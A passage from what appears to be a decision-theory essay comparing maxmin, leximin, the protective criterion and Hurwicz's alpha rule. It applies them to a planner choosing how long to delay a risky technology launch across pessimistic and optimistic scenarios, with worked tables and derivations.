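| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

No assignment can raise worker 1 above 0.4, so maxmin ranks all three equally. It still does after we delete workers 1 and 2, whom the choice does not affect, because the minimum in every row is then 0.6. Yet A is worse than B for two workers and better for none. Leximin ranks C first, then B, then A. C ranks above B because its sorted row ends in 0.8 and B's ends in 0.7.

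The protective criterion lies between maxmin and leximin. Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, compare the three rules and characterise them by axioms. To compare two options under the protective criterion, the planner drops every scenario in which they have the same value and compares their minima over the rest. The planner does this separately for each pair, which can remove more scenarios than dropping only those in which every option on the list has the same value. In the example, A and B differ only for workers 4 and 5, where B's minimum is 0.7 and A's is 0.6, so B is better. C also beats A. But B and C differ for workers 3 and 5, and each has a minimum of 0.6 there, so they tie.

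The protective criterion also chooses launching in 10 years. An equivalent definition, which Fortemps and Pirlot credit to Behringer, gives a reason for the choice. Compared with launching in 50 years, launching in 10 raises the chance of a secured future in Fragile from 0.218 to 0.606. It lowers the chance in Hard from 0.838 to 0.445, but that is still better than the 0.218 Fragile would have had, so in Behringer's terms Hard has "no reason for regret". The same reasoning is much less persuasive for choosing 10 years over 25. The earlier date gains 17 percentage points in Fragile and loses 26 in Hard, and it is chosen only because its 0.445 in Hard exceeds the later date's 0.432 in Fragile.

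Leximin can also be described in terms of beliefs. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a chooser who has an ordered list of beliefs, maximises expected value under the first, and uses each later one only to break remaining ties. If there are finitely many options and the chooser can also draw lots among them, the leximin choice is best under some such list that puts worse scenarios earlier. A leximin chooser therefore acts as if each worse scenario were infinitely more likely than any better one.

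In the launch problem, her first belief is that Unsolvable is certain, which makes all dates tie. If she may draw lots, leximin gives 10 years a 63% chance and 25 years a 37% chance, for an expected value of 0.54 in both Hard and Fragile. The second belief, which supports this lottery, puts 40% on Hard and 60% on Fragile. These beliefs are derived from the values in the table and are not her own estimates. Together they describe someone who is certain of doom but plans in case she is wrong.

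### A jump at exactly zero

Leximin compares second-worst values only when the worst values are exactly tied. With Nearly Unsolvable on the list in place of Unsolvable, the four worst values differ slightly, so leximin chooses 50 years, as maxmin does. It makes the same choice at any lower rate of safety progress above zero, but at exactly zero it switches to 10 years. At a rate of one part in a billion a year, waiting 50 years instead of 10 improves the worst case by less than four chances in 100 million but worsens the result in Fragile by 39 percentage points.

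The jump is larger if planners can choose any date. Maxmin has a single best date whenever the rate of progress in the bleakest scenario is positive, so leximin recommends the same date, which approaches 500 years as the rate approaches zero. At exactly zero, leximin recommends about 15 years. Two planners whose lists differ by an undetectable amount therefore both get a recommendation under leximin, but their recommended dates can be nearly five centuries apart.

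A defender of leximin could reply that Unsolvable might be a claim of principle, for instance that no method could ever align a superintelligent system, rather than a limiting case of slow progress. Its zero would then be exact. But a planner who cannot exclude that claim can hardly exclude very slow progress either. If she lists both Unsolvable and Nearly Unsolvable, the zeros tie, Nearly Unsolvable supplies the second-worst values, and leximin chooses 50 years. Leximin chooses 10 years only if she considers it possible that safety work is useless but rules out that it is almost useless.

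The jump comes from the condition that only the order of outcomes matters, so an advantage of four in 100 million at the bottom of the row counts for as much as an advantage of one half. Fortemps and Pirlot recommend rules of this kind for data such as degrees of satisfaction, which put numbers on a feeling and whose differences may mean little. But V is a probability within a scenario, so a difference of 0.39 really is larger than a difference of 0.00000004, and leximin discards that information.

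The planner could not easily find a smoother rule with the same advantages. Maskin proves that, for ordinary numerical utilities, only one rule ranks options consistently across menus, respects dominance, ignores labels, disregards scenarios that no option affects and never jumps in this way. That rule gives all scenarios equal weight, which the planner has already rejected as an implicit claim about probability.

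### Counting scenarios

The planner also objected to equal weights because they depend on how she lists the scenarios, and leximin can have the same fault. Suppose she must choose between an early and a late launch under two scenarios. In scenario a, an early launch is certain to fail, but research gives a late launch an 80% chance of success. In scenario b, another catastrophe is certain to come before the late launch, but an early launch has a 60% chance of success.

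| Option | Scenario a | Scenario b |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.6 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0 |

The worst values tie at 0, so leximin chooses Late because 0.8 is higher than 0.6. If she divides b into two scenarios, one with life on Mars and one without, Early's values become 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and Late's become 0, 0 and 0.8. The second-worst value is now 0.6 for Early and 0 for Late, so leximin chooses Early. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses a similar example against equal weights, in which an investor's choice changes when she learns that Mars is lifeless.

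Fortemps and Pirlot's account of the rules in terms of thresholds explains the reversal. For any threshold, the planner can list the scenarios in which an option exceeds it. Leximin compares the number of scenarios on each list, starting from the lowest threshold, and dividing a scenario changes that number. The protective criterion depends instead on whether one list contains the other. Duplicates are either all on a list or all off it, so dividing b doesn't change whether one list contains the other, and Early and Late tie both before and after.

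The drawback of that stability is that ties under the protective criterion do not carry over from one pair to the next. A third option, Botched, shows this. It is a late launch with poorer preparation, worth 0.7 in scenario a and 0 in scenario b. Late is better than Botched because they differ only in a, where Late is worth more. But Early ties with both. A planner who treats a tie as permission to switch could go from Late to Early and then to Botched, ending up with a plan that is worse than her first in one scenario and better in none.

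Splitting does no harm in the running example, where leximin would still choose 10 years if the planner copied Hard or Fragile a hundred times. Copying a value cannot change the minimum of a row, so maxmin ignores duplicates. If deletion followed by maxmin gives a single answer, leximin therefore gives the same answer however she divides her scenarios. Splitting can change leximin's answer only when deletion and maxmin leave a tie. Gustafsson proves that no rule that meets four other plausible conditions is wholly immune to splitting, so this fault is not unique to leximin.

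She might try to merge scenarios that are the same. Gustafsson considers a principle that treats two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He includes all possible options, not just the available ones, so that the list of states doesn't change with the menu, but he concedes that this would probably enormously increase the number of states. For example, a possible bet on life on Mars would separate the two versions of b. Even a principle that merged all exact copies would leave near-copies separate. If an early launch has a 60% chance in one version of b and a 61% chance in the other, the two are distinct scenarios, and leximin again switches to Early.

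Near-copies are unavoidable here because h, p and r can take any value in a range. Suppose the planner accepts every rate of safety progress from 0 to 5% a year in a world where a launch today is certain to fail. Each date is then worth 0 at a rate of zero, and there is no second-worst value, because every positive rate has a smaller positive rate below it. Deleting the rate of zero does not help, since the values at the remaining rates still come arbitrarily close to 0. The protective criterion fails for the same reason. All dates after today tie again, and leximin cannot break the tie. Kambhampati's definition avoids the difficulty by assuming a finite number of states.

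The planner could replace the second-worst value with a quantile, such as the value that a date exceeds in 90% of scenarios. But with infinitely many scenarios, "90%" has no meaning until the planner chooses a measure, which assigns a share of the scenarios to each range of parameters. Suppose that p = 1, the background hazard is 0.2% a year and the rate of safety progress is between 0.5% and 5% a year. If equal intervals of the rate count as equal shares, the value of a launch in 50 years exceeds 0.34 in 90% of scenarios. The planner could also describe the same scenarios by the time that safety work needs to halve the risk, which ranges from about 14 to 139 years. If equal intervals of that time count as equal shares, the figure is 0.22 instead of 0.34. The launch would therefore rank above an option whose figure is 0.3 on both measures if the planner used the first measure, but below it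 if the planner used the second.

A measure that assigns shares adding up to 1 has the mathematical form of a probability. In the choice between Early and Late, leximin picks the option that is doomed in fewer scenarios, and its continuous version would pick the option that is doomed in a smaller share of them. If the shares were probabilities, this would minimise the probability of doom. If the measure is only a convention, as the planner may insist, then the recommended date depends on that convention.

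### Floors and tolerances

The trouble with near-ties suggests that the planner should ignore very small differences. The simplest way is to use a fixed floor, counting every value below 0.05 as 0.05 before applying leximin. With Nearly Unsolvable on the list, all four worst values become 0.05, so the second-worst values break the tie and leximin again ranks 10 years first. If she can choose any date, it again ranks about 15 years first.

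With the floor, leximin's choice still jumps, but at a different safety rate. At a safety rate of 0.11% a year in the bleakest scenario, a launch in 50 years is worth 0.048 there, which the floor raises to 0.05, and leximin chooses 10 years. At 0.12% it is worth 0.053, just above the floor, and leximin chooses 50. This jump is easier to defend, because waiting now improves the worst case by about four percentage points over a launch in 10 years, rather than by a few parts in a billion. The floor also needs an extra rule against dominated options, since it treats a 4% chance of survival as no better than none.

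The choice of floor matters, though less than one might fear. When the list contains Nearly Unsolvable, Hard, Fragile and Easy, leximin chooses as follows.

| Floor | Date chosen by leximin |
|---|---|
| 0.02 or lower | 50 years |
| 0.03 to 0.44 | 10 years |
| 0.45 to 0.83 | 50 years |
| 0.84 to 0.97 | now |

Floors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 all give a wait of 10 years, so a planner does not have to choose between them. Higher floors remove the differences between dates in more scenarios, and the choice then depends on the scenarios where the dates still differ. A floor between 0.45 and 0.83 removes the low values in Fragile that had counted against waiting 50 years. A high floor therefore makes the rule less protective against the worst cases, which leximin is supposed to guard against.

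With a tolerance, the planner compares two dates at a time and treats their worst values as tied if they differ by less than a fixed amount. If they tie, the planner compares the second-worst values in the same way, and so on. With a tolerance of 0.05 and Unsolvable on the list, 10 years and 25 years tie in the worst case and again in the second-worst, where they differ by 0.013. The third-worst value is 0.606 for 10 years and 0.706 for 25 years, so 25 years is better, and it also beats the other two dates. A tolerance of 0.05 and a floor of 0.05 therefore lead to launch dates 15 years apart.

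A tolerance can also make the planner's preferences run in a circle. Set it at 0.01, and let safety work in the bleakest scenario progress at 0.035% a year, with p = 1 and h = 0.002 as before. The three later dates then have these values:

| Launch date | Worst | Second-worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0034 | 0.445 |
| 25 years | 0.0083 | 0.432 |
| 50 years | 0.0157 | 0.218 |

The worst values for 10 and 25 years tie within the tolerance, and 10 years wins on the second-worst value. The worst values for 25 and 50 years also tie, and 25 years wins. But the worst values for 10 and 50 years differ by 0.0123, which is more than the tolerance, so 50 years beats 10. Each of the three dates therefore loses to one of the others, and all three beat launching now.

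Savage wrote that noticing such a cycle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable, much as finding a contradiction in his beliefs would. Manski is less troubled by cycles, because he finds a clear reason for preferences to be transitive only when dominance orders the options, and none of these three dates dominates another. But his defence doesn't help the planner much, because she faces all three dates at once and can't choose one with a rule that ranks each of them below another.

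She can avoid the cycle by comparing all the dates at once. She keeps every date whose worst value is within 0.01 of the highest, which leaves 25 and 50 years, and then chooses 25 because its second-worst value is better. If a launch in 50 years became impossible, though, 10 years would also qualify, and she would choose it over 25. Her choice would therefore change because she lost a date she had not chosen. Manski would probably accept this, since he cares only about the menu she faces, but anyone who accepts Maskin's condition of consistency across menus would not.

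The model's imprecision gives no special reason to adopt a floor, which ignores differences only at the bottom of the scale. The model is surely too crude to distinguish a 2% chance from none, but it is also too crude to distinguish 0.445 from 0.432, the difference that decides between 10 and 25 years. Because the imprecision affects the whole scale, it supports a tolerance instead, which has the problems just described.

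A moral threshold would apply only at the bottom of the scale. Rawls recommended maxmin where it secures a minimum that people can accept, and a 2% chance of survival is not such a minimum. The planner might say that a scenario should not determine her choice if no date offers an acceptable chance in it. But few people would find a 6% chance acceptable either. If she thinks the minimum should be an even chance, her floor is 0.5, and under leximin she is back to choosing 50 years. The threshold also has an uncomfortable implication when the survival of humanity is at stake, because people who are almost sure to die usually think a 4% chance of rescue is well worth having.

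The floor is probably attractive for a simpler reason, which is that waiting 50 years instead of 10 looks like a bad trade. It would gain about two percentage points in Nearly Unsolvable and lose 39 in Fragile. But that judgment compares the size of a gain in one scenario with the size of a loss in another, which leximin never does. If such comparisons are legitimate at the bottom of the scale, they are also legitimate further up, where leximin prefers 10 years to 25 even though the later date gains more in Hard than it loses in Fragile and Easy together.

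## What does Hurwicz's rule choose when every date has a doomed scenario?

Unlike leximin, Hurwicz's rule weighs a gain in an option's worst case against a loss in its best case, at a rate set by alpha. For ten more points in the worst case, a planner with an alpha of 0.5 would give up as many as ten in the best case, and one with an alpha of 0.9 as many as ninety. When the worst values are equal, no date offers a gain in the worst case to weigh against a loss in the best.

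### Hurwicz's notes of 1951

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in a three-page note in February 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post on the rule's origins. He wrote the note for the discussion papers of the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. He was interested in choices for which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, and he thought Savage's theory of expected utility did not cover them.

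The post also reports that Hurwicz cared less about this formula than about the class of rules that depend only on an option's best and worst values. He argued that if ignorance means that the evidence favours no scenario and that splitting a scenario in two should change nothing, then with two further mild assumptions the values between the extremes cannot affect the ranking. He and the economist Kenneth Arrow published a tidier version of the argument in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972). When the paper appeared again in 1977, they stressed that their criterion, unlike theories of subjective probability, does not require a fixed list of scenarios.

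This gives the rule an advantage over leximin. Early and Late are each doomed in one of two scenarios. Early scores 0.6(1 − alpha) and Late scores 0.8(1 − alpha), so Late scores higher for any alpha below 1. This remains true however often the planner divides a scenario according to whether there is life on Mars.

### Why alpha drops out

Suppose that every date has the same worst value m, and write M(T) for the best value of launching at T. With a for alpha, the score of a date is

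H(T) = am + (1 − a)M(T)

The first term is the same for every date, so it cancels when the planner subtracts one score from another:

H(T₁) − H(T₂) = (1 − a)(M(T₁) − M(T₂))

If alpha is below 1, the factor 1 − alpha is positive, so the date with the higher best value has the higher score. The ranking is therefore the same as under maximax, whether alpha is 0.01 or 0.99. If alpha is exactly 1, the factor is zero and all the dates tie, as they do under maxmin.

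With Unsolvable on the planner's list, m is 0 for every date. Every date has its best value in Easy, and launching now has the highest of these four values, so Hurwicz's rule chooses to launch now. If the planner may pick any date, the rule chooses the best date in Easy, about ten weeks away.

Letting alpha vary with the best and worst values, as some rules in Hurwicz's wider class do, would not help. If two dates have the same worst value, no rule in that class can rank the one with the higher best value below the other, because raising an option's best value never lowers its ranking.

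Without Unsolvable, the rule gives very different advice. Launching in 10 years has a higher worst value and a higher best value than launching in 25 or 50, so the choice is between 10 years and now. Compared with launching now, waiting ten years raises the worst value by 0.345 and lowers the best by 0.007. Waiting scores higher if 0.345a > 0.007(1 − a), which holds for any alpha above about 0.02. Only an almost complete optimist would therefore launch now. The table below gives the scores for a fairly strong pessimist, with an alpha of 0.9.

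| Launch date | Worst value without Unsolvable | Best value | Score without Unsolvable | Score with Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.100 | 0.980 | 0.188 | 0.098 |
| 10 years | 0.445 | 0.973 | 0.498 | 0.097 |
| 25 years | 0.432 | 0.950 | 0.484 | 0.095 |
| 50 years | 0.218 | 0.905 | 0.286 | 0.090 |

Adding Unsolvable, a scenario that no launch date can affect, thus changes the recommendation of Hurwicz's rule from a ten-year delay to an immediate launch. Under maxmin, the same addition only removes the recommendation. The direction of the change is also strange, because the planner has only become more pessimistic about launching. Before the addition, nine-tenths of the weight fell on Hard or Fragile, where the date matters a great deal. That weight now falls on Unsolvable, where the date makes no difference, so the remaining tenth, on Easy, determines the choice.

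Compared with waiting ten years, launching now lowers the chance of a secured future by 34 percentage points in Hard, but raises it by 9 points in Fragile and by less than one point in Easy. Hurwicz's rule chooses the early launch solely because of the gain in Easy. A planner could defend the same choice by arguing that the gain in Fragile outweighs the loss in Hard, but the rule does not compare the two.

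The society has something to lose, because it is doomed only if Unsolvable is true. That counts against defending Hurwicz's rule by saying that a society with nothing to lose in the worst case should aim for the best case. Sunstein gives similar advice for equal downsides, but he requires an immeasurably better upside, and here the best values of launching now and launching in 10 years differ by 0.007.

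The planner could remove Unsolvable from the list before she applies the rule, as leximin in effect does, and that would restore the ten-year delay. This would not help with Early and Late, because each scenario there dooms one option and spares the other, so the choice matters in both. The worst values are still both 0, and alpha still drops out. She would also have no grounds to remove Nearly Unsolvable, where the dates differ slightly and alpha regains some influence.

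### The most hopeful scenario sets the date

Maximax need not favour an early launch. It does so in the running example because the most hopeful scenario on the list happens to be one in which a launch today is already fairly safe. Suppose that the planner finds Easy too rosy and replaces it with Moderate, which has the same background hazard of 0.2% and the same 10% yearly rate of safety progress, but a transition risk today of 20% instead of 2%. Moderate then gives every date its best value. The date that Binder's formula recommends for it is

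T = (1/0.1) ln(0.2 × 0.102/0.002) = 10 ln(10.2) ≈ 23 years

Hurwicz's rule chooses this date for any alpha below 1. The planner still has the same views about Unsolvable, Hard and Fragile, and is just as pessimistic as before. The next table varies the transition risk in the most hopeful scenario and holds the hazard and the rate of safety progress fixed.

| Transition risk today in the most hopeful scenario | Date chosen for any alpha below 1 |
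|---|---|
| 1% | now |
| 2% | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 9 years |
| 10% | 16 years |
| 20% | 23 years |
| 50% | 32 years |

If she lists several of these scenarios together, the one with the lowest risk determines the rule's choice. If she removes Easy without replacing it, the rule chooses a launch in 63 years. The best case is then a late launch in Hard, the scenario in which a launch today would almost certainly fail.

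A more hopeful scenario can also call for a longer wait. Suppose the planner adds a Quiet scenario in which the only background danger is Ord's natural risk of 0.0001% a year, the transition risk is 50% today, and safety work reduces it at 10% a year. Waiting adds so little risk in Quiet that a launch after 108 years would secure the future with a probability of 0.9999. No launch date in Easy gives as high a probability. With Quiet, Easy and Unsolvable as the scenarios, Hurwicz's rule therefore selects a wait of 108 years.

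Maxmin had the same weakness with the worst case, where the planner's choice of scenario moved the date by decades. Gardiner and Hopster propose plausibility tests for threats, and a planner using Hurwicz's rule would need a similar test for best-case scenarios. That test would have to be fine enough to choose between a transition risk of 2% and one of 10%. Both are within the range of what informed people believe, and the choice between them as the best case moves the launch by 16 years.

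### From scenarios to sets of probabilities

Economists often apply Hurwicz's weighting to probability distributions instead of single scenarios. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, represent the ambiguity that a person perceives by a set of probability distributions, and they model her attitude to that ambiguity separately. They give axioms for a special case, alpha-maxmin expected utility. As Xia (2020) sets out the formula in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, it scores an option as

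a × (lowest expected utility over the set) + (1 − a) × (highest expected utility over the set)

Xia interprets this as a game between two selves. One self dislikes uncertainty and picks the distribution under which the option looks worst, while the other seeks uncertainty and picks the one under which it looks best. The option is worth its expected utility under a mixture of the two distributions. In the launch problem, the first self assigns probability 1 to Unsolvable whatever the date, so it doesn't affect which date wins.

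The two versions of the rule coincide if the set contains every distribution over the planner's scenarios. An expected value is an average, so it lies between the worst and best values, and it equals one of them when all the probability is on the worst or best scenario. The two versions therefore also coincide with a smaller set, as long as it includes, for each date, a distribution that makes the worst scenario certain and one that makes the best scenario certain.

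Within each scenario, the planner's V is an expected utility that counts a secured future as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. If she applied Hurwicz's rule directly to the outcomes instead of to V, every date would have a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 1, because a launch can fail even in Easy and succeed even in Hard. Every date would then score 1 − alpha, with or without Unsolvable. The rule can rank the dates only because she trusts the probabilities within each scenario, even though she assigns none to the scenarios themselves.

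The versions can give different results when she excludes some distributions. Suppose she sets the same 90% limit on the probability of Unsolvable that helped her under maxmin, and accepts every distribution within it. Each date's lowest expected value is then a tenth of its worst value in the other scenarios, or 0.010 for launching now and 0.045 for 10 years. Its highest expected value is still its value in Easy. With these values, 10 years beats launching now if alpha is above 0.17.

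| Upper limit on the probability of Unsolvable | 10 years is best if alpha is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.67 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 |
| none | no value of alpha |

A fairly weak claim is therefore enough to restore the delay for most pessimists, but it has to set an upper limit on the probability of doom. A lower limit, such as a probability of at least 10% for Unsolvable, would only reduce every date's best value by the same proportion, and the society would still launch now. A planner who refuses to set any upper limit gains nothing by moving from scenarios to distributions.

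Xia notes that alpha can differ from option to option in the general model of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. Alpha could then affect the ranking of dates, because a planner who was more pessimistic about early dates than about late ones could give the late ones higher scores. But she would need a reason for that difference, and choosing alpha separately for each date could produce any ranking she liked.

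### Dates that tie at both ends

When the worst values are equal, Hurwicz's rule ranks dates by their best values, which can also tie. Suppose the planner lists ten scenarios. A launch on date A fails for certain in one of them and succeeds for certain in the other nine, while a launch on B succeeds for certain in one and fails for certain in nine. Both dates have a worst value of 0 and a best value of 1, so Hurwicz's rule gives each a score of 1 − alpha. Leximin prefers A, because the second-worst value is 1 for A and 0 for B.

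Hurwicz could defend this tie. If the list of scenarios is arbitrary, a count of nine against one means little, because the planner might have split one scenario into nine and could as easily have split the other. This defense is fair if A fails in the one scenario where B succeeds. It doesn't work if A's doomed scenario is among B's nine, because A is then better in eight scenarios and worse in none, and no regrouping can make B look as good.

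*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a sequel to the blog post on the rule's origins, makes this objection with a three-scenario example. Two options have the same worst and best values, but one has a higher value in the remaining scenario. That option weakly dominates the other, yet Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally for every alpha.

The running example has the same fault if the planner adds a Perfect scenario, in which the launch is safe on any date and the society faces no other danger. Every date is then worth 1 in Perfect and 0 in Unsolvable, so all four dates score 1 − alpha, as does the idle delay of ten years without safety work. The rule therefore permits the idle delay, as maxmin did, whereas without Perfect it rejects that delay in favour of launching now, because the delay lowers the best value. Manski's remedy would again remove only the idle delay and leave the other dates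 tied.

If the most hopeful scenario falls slightly short of perfection, a very small difference in risk breaks the tie. Suppose that scenario's only background danger is Ord's natural risk. If the launch carries no risk, the rule chooses an immediate launch. If the launch carries a risk of one in a thousand today and safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year, the rule chooses a 46-year wait. The wait improves the best case by less than one chance in a thousand, but the rule gives that improvement priority over any effect in Hard or Fragile.

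### Gaspars-Wieloch's modified rules

In *Modifications of the Hurwicz's decision rule*, Gaspars-Wieloch (2013) illustrates both faults with business examples. In the simpler one, the first option pays 5 in one of five scenarios and 1 in the rest, while the second pays 1 in one scenario and 5 in the rest. Hurwicz's rule gives both options a score of 5 − 4 × alpha, which she calls unfair to the second.

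Gaspars-Wieloch's main example is a choice between three investment projects, P1, P2 and P3, with profits in millions of dollars. P1 and P2 have the same worst value, as the launch dates do, so P1 beats P2 for any alpha below 1 because its best profit is 10 instead of 9.5. Yet P2 earns far more than P1 in four of the five scenarios. P1 also beats the cautious P3 for any alpha below 0.83. Gaspars-Wieloch finds it illogical for a moderate pessimist, with an alpha of 0.7, to choose a project that pays the minimum in four of the five scenarios.

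She proposes two modified rules, APO and SAPO. APO replaces the single worst and best values with averages of several bad and several good ones. The number of values in each average is the number of scenarios times alpha or 1 − alpha, whichever is smaller, rounded up. With five scenarios and an alpha of 0.3 or 0.7, each average covers two values. SAPO adds a requirement that a value be close to the option's best or worst to count as good or bad. In her example, it must lie within 35% of the option's range from that end. SAPO also gives a bonus for several good values and a penalty for several bad ones.

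| Project | Profits in the five scenarios | Hurwicz, alpha 0.3 / 0.7 | APO, alpha 0.3 / 0.7 | SAPO, alpha 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7.3 / 3.7 | 4.15 / 2.35 | 7.24 / 3.56 |
| P2 | 1, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 6.95 / 3.55 | 8.23 / 6.53 | 8.28 / 4.12 |
| P3 | 4, 5, 2, 5, 4 | 4.1 / 2.9 | 4.4 / 3.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 |

Both modified rules put P2 first at both levels of pessimism, as she wanted. They also avoid the immediate launch at these levels when applied to the four launch dates with Unsolvable on the list. APO chooses 25 years and SAPO chooses 50.

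However, neither rule reliably fixes the problem. When alpha is close to 0 or 1, APO averages only one value at each end, which makes it the same as Hurwicz's rule. With four scenarios, this happens as soon as alpha reaches 0.75. A planner with an alpha of 0.74 would wait 25 years, while a slightly more pessimistic planner with an alpha of 0.76 would launch now.

APO also depends on how the planner divides her scenarios. With an alpha of 0.5, it scores Early at 0.3 and Late at 0.4. If she splits scenario b according to whether there is life on Mars, the scores become 0.45 and 0.2, and it chooses Early instead. Because the rule weights the middle values by counting scenarios, it depends on how they are listed, which Hurwicz had wanted to avoid. Gaspars-Wieloch takes the list as given, which suits an investor whose experts have supplied five forecasts better than it suits a planner who has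 drawn up the scenarios herself.

SAPO has a worse defect, since it can lower an option's score when one of the option's outcomes improves. With an alpha of 0.7, launching now scores 0.341, and its two bad values are 0 in Unsolvable and 0.100 in Hard. If the value in Hard rose to 0.445 and nothing else changed, it would no longer count as bad. The average of the bad values would then drop to 0, and the score would fall to 0.315.

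## How does the chosen alpha change the recommended delay?

With Unsolvable on the list, all values of alpha below 1 lead to the same date, because the worst values tie. Alpha begins to matter when the worst values differ, even slightly. Nearly Unsolvable, where a launch today is certain to fail and safety work progresses at 0.05% a year, makes them differ, so it replaces Unsolvable in the first calculations below.

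### The alpha at which a later date takes over

M(T) and a stand for the best value and alpha, as before, but the worst value m(T) now varies with the date. Take an earlier date T₁ and a later date T₂, and suppose that the earlier one has the better best case and the later one the better worst case. The difference between their scores is

H(T₂) − H(T₁) = a[m(T₂) − m(T₁)] − (1 − a)[M(T₁) − M(T₂)]

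The first bracket is the gain in the worst case from waiting until T₂, and the second is the loss in the best case. Call them G and L. The later date scores higher if aG > (1 − a)L. Adding aL to both sides gives a(L + G) > L, so the later date wins if alpha is above

a* = L/(L + G) = [M(T₁) − M(T₂)] / ([M(T₁) − M(T₂)] + [m(T₂) − m(T₁)])

The formula is needed only if one date has the better worst case and the other has the better best case. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) studies people who rank one option above another only if both its worst and its best case are at least as good. In the paper's example, a basketball scout judges young players by their "floor" and "ceiling", and cannot compare two players if one has the higher floor and the other the higher ceiling. The paper proves that if the scout has to rank everyone, and the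 full ranking meets some standard conditions, it must follow Hurwicz's weighting, with one value of alpha for all pairs.

When the list includes Nearly Unsolvable, the choice between any two dates is like the scout's, because postponing raises the worst value and lowers the best.

| Launch date | Worst value (Nearly Unsolvable) | Best value (Easy) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0.9800 | 0.9800 |
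| 10 years | 0.0049 | 0.9730 | 0.9681 |
| 25 years | 0.0118 | 0.9497 | 0.9379 |
| 50 years | 0.0223 | 0.9047 | 0.8824 |

Waiting 10 years instead of launching now lowers the best-case value by 0.0070 and raises the worst-case value by 0.0049, so the planner switches to waiting 10 years when alpha, the weight on the worst case, reaches 0.0070/0.0119, or 0.59. Moving from 10 years to 25 lowers the best case by 0.0233 and raises the worst by 0.0069, so the next switch is at 0.77. Moving from 25 years to 50 lowers the best case by 0.0450 and raises the worst by 0.0105, so the last switch is at 0.81.

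| Alpha | Date chosen |
|---|---|
| below 0.59 | now |
| 0.59 to 0.77 | 10 years |
| 0.77 to 0.81 | 25 years |
| above 0.81 | 50 years |

Two planners with alphas of 0.75 and 0.85 are both fairly strong pessimists and agree on every fact about the launch, but one waits 10 years and the other 50.

The switching points also depend on how bad the worst scenario is. As the worst values approach each other, G shrinks towards zero while L stays the same, so L/(L + G) tends to 1. The next table gives the alpha above which each wait becomes better than the next shorter one, for different rates of safety progress in Nearly Unsolvable.

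| Safety progress in the bleakest scenario | 10 years beats now above | 25 beats 10 above | 50 beats 25 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.05% a year | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.005% a year | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| 0.0005% a year | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 0 | no value | no value | no value |

A planner with an alpha of 0.9 waits 50 years if the rate is 0.05%, but launches now if it is 0.005%. Under maxmin, by contrast, a lower rate lengthened the wait. Hurwicz's rule has an advantage over leximin here, because for any alpha below 1 an immediate launch is already best under the rule when the rate is low enough, so the recommended delay doesn't jump when the rate reaches exactly zero. But the planner has to know the rate in her bleakest scenario to within a factor of ten, or she cannot tell whether she should choose the longest wait on the list or no wait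 at all.

### Choosing from all dates

If the planner may pick any date, the delay grows smoothly with alpha, though very unevenly. For the first 106 years, Nearly Unsolvable is always the worst scenario and Easy always the best. Both have a hazard of 0.2%, so the score is

H(T) = e^(−0.002T)[1 − a e^(−0.0005T) − (1 − a) × 0.02e^(−0.1T)]

The last term comes from the remaining transition risk in Easy, which falls below 0.1% after 30 years. Without that term, the score is Binder's V with alpha in place of the starting risk p and with a safety progress rate of 0.05%. Alpha then works like a probability, so a planner with an alpha of 0.82 acts like someone who assigns 82% to Nearly Unsolvable and 18% to Easy.

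Binder's threshold h/(h + r) is here 0.002/0.0025, or 0.8, and the best date for long waits is approximately

T = 2,000 ln(a/0.8)

The factor of 2,000 is one divided by the rate of safety progress. Because this factor is so large, raising alpha by just 0.01 when it is near 0.82 adds about 24 years to the recommended delay.

| Alpha | Best date |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 | 3 years |
| 0.7 | 9 years |
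| 0.8 | 27 years |
| 0.82 | 52 years |
| 0.84 | 98 years |
| 0.844 and above | 106 years |

Raising alpha from 0.80 to 0.844 lengthens the delay from 27 years to 106, an increase equal to nearly three-quarters of the longest possible delay. The delay stops growing at 106 years, the date chosen under maxmin, because Fragile then becomes the worst scenario.

### When pessimism shortens the wait

In these tables a more pessimistic planner always waits longer, but this does not hold for every list of scenarios. Whether it holds depends on the gap between the best and worst values at each date, D(T) = M(T) − m(T). The score of a date is M(T) − aD(T), so alpha sets the penalty for a wide gap.

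Suppose that a planner with alpha a₁ chooses T₁, and a more pessimistic planner with alpha a₂ chooses T₂. Each date scores at least as high as the other by the standard of the planner who chose it:

M(T₁) − a₁D(T₁) ≥ M(T₂) − a₁D(T₂)

M(T₂) − a₂D(T₂) ≥ M(T₁) − a₂D(T₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the M terms and leaves

(a₂ − a₁)(D(T₁) − D(T₂)) ≥ 0

Since a₂ is larger than a₁, D(T₂) cannot be larger than D(T₁), so the more pessimistic planner never chooses a date with a wider gap than the less pessimistic one does. More pessimism therefore never shortens the delay if the gap falls steadily as T grows, as it does with Nearly Unsolvable and Easy, and never lengthens it if the gap rises steadily.

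The second case arises if the planner's list contains only Hard and Fragile.

| Launch date | Worst value | Best value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.100 (Hard) | 0.700 (Fragile) | 0.600 |
| 10 years | 0.445 (Hard) | 0.606 (Fragile) | 0.161 |
| 25 years | 0.432 (Fragile) | 0.706 (Hard) | 0.274 |
| 50 years | 0.218 (Fragile) | 0.838 (Hard) | 0.620 |

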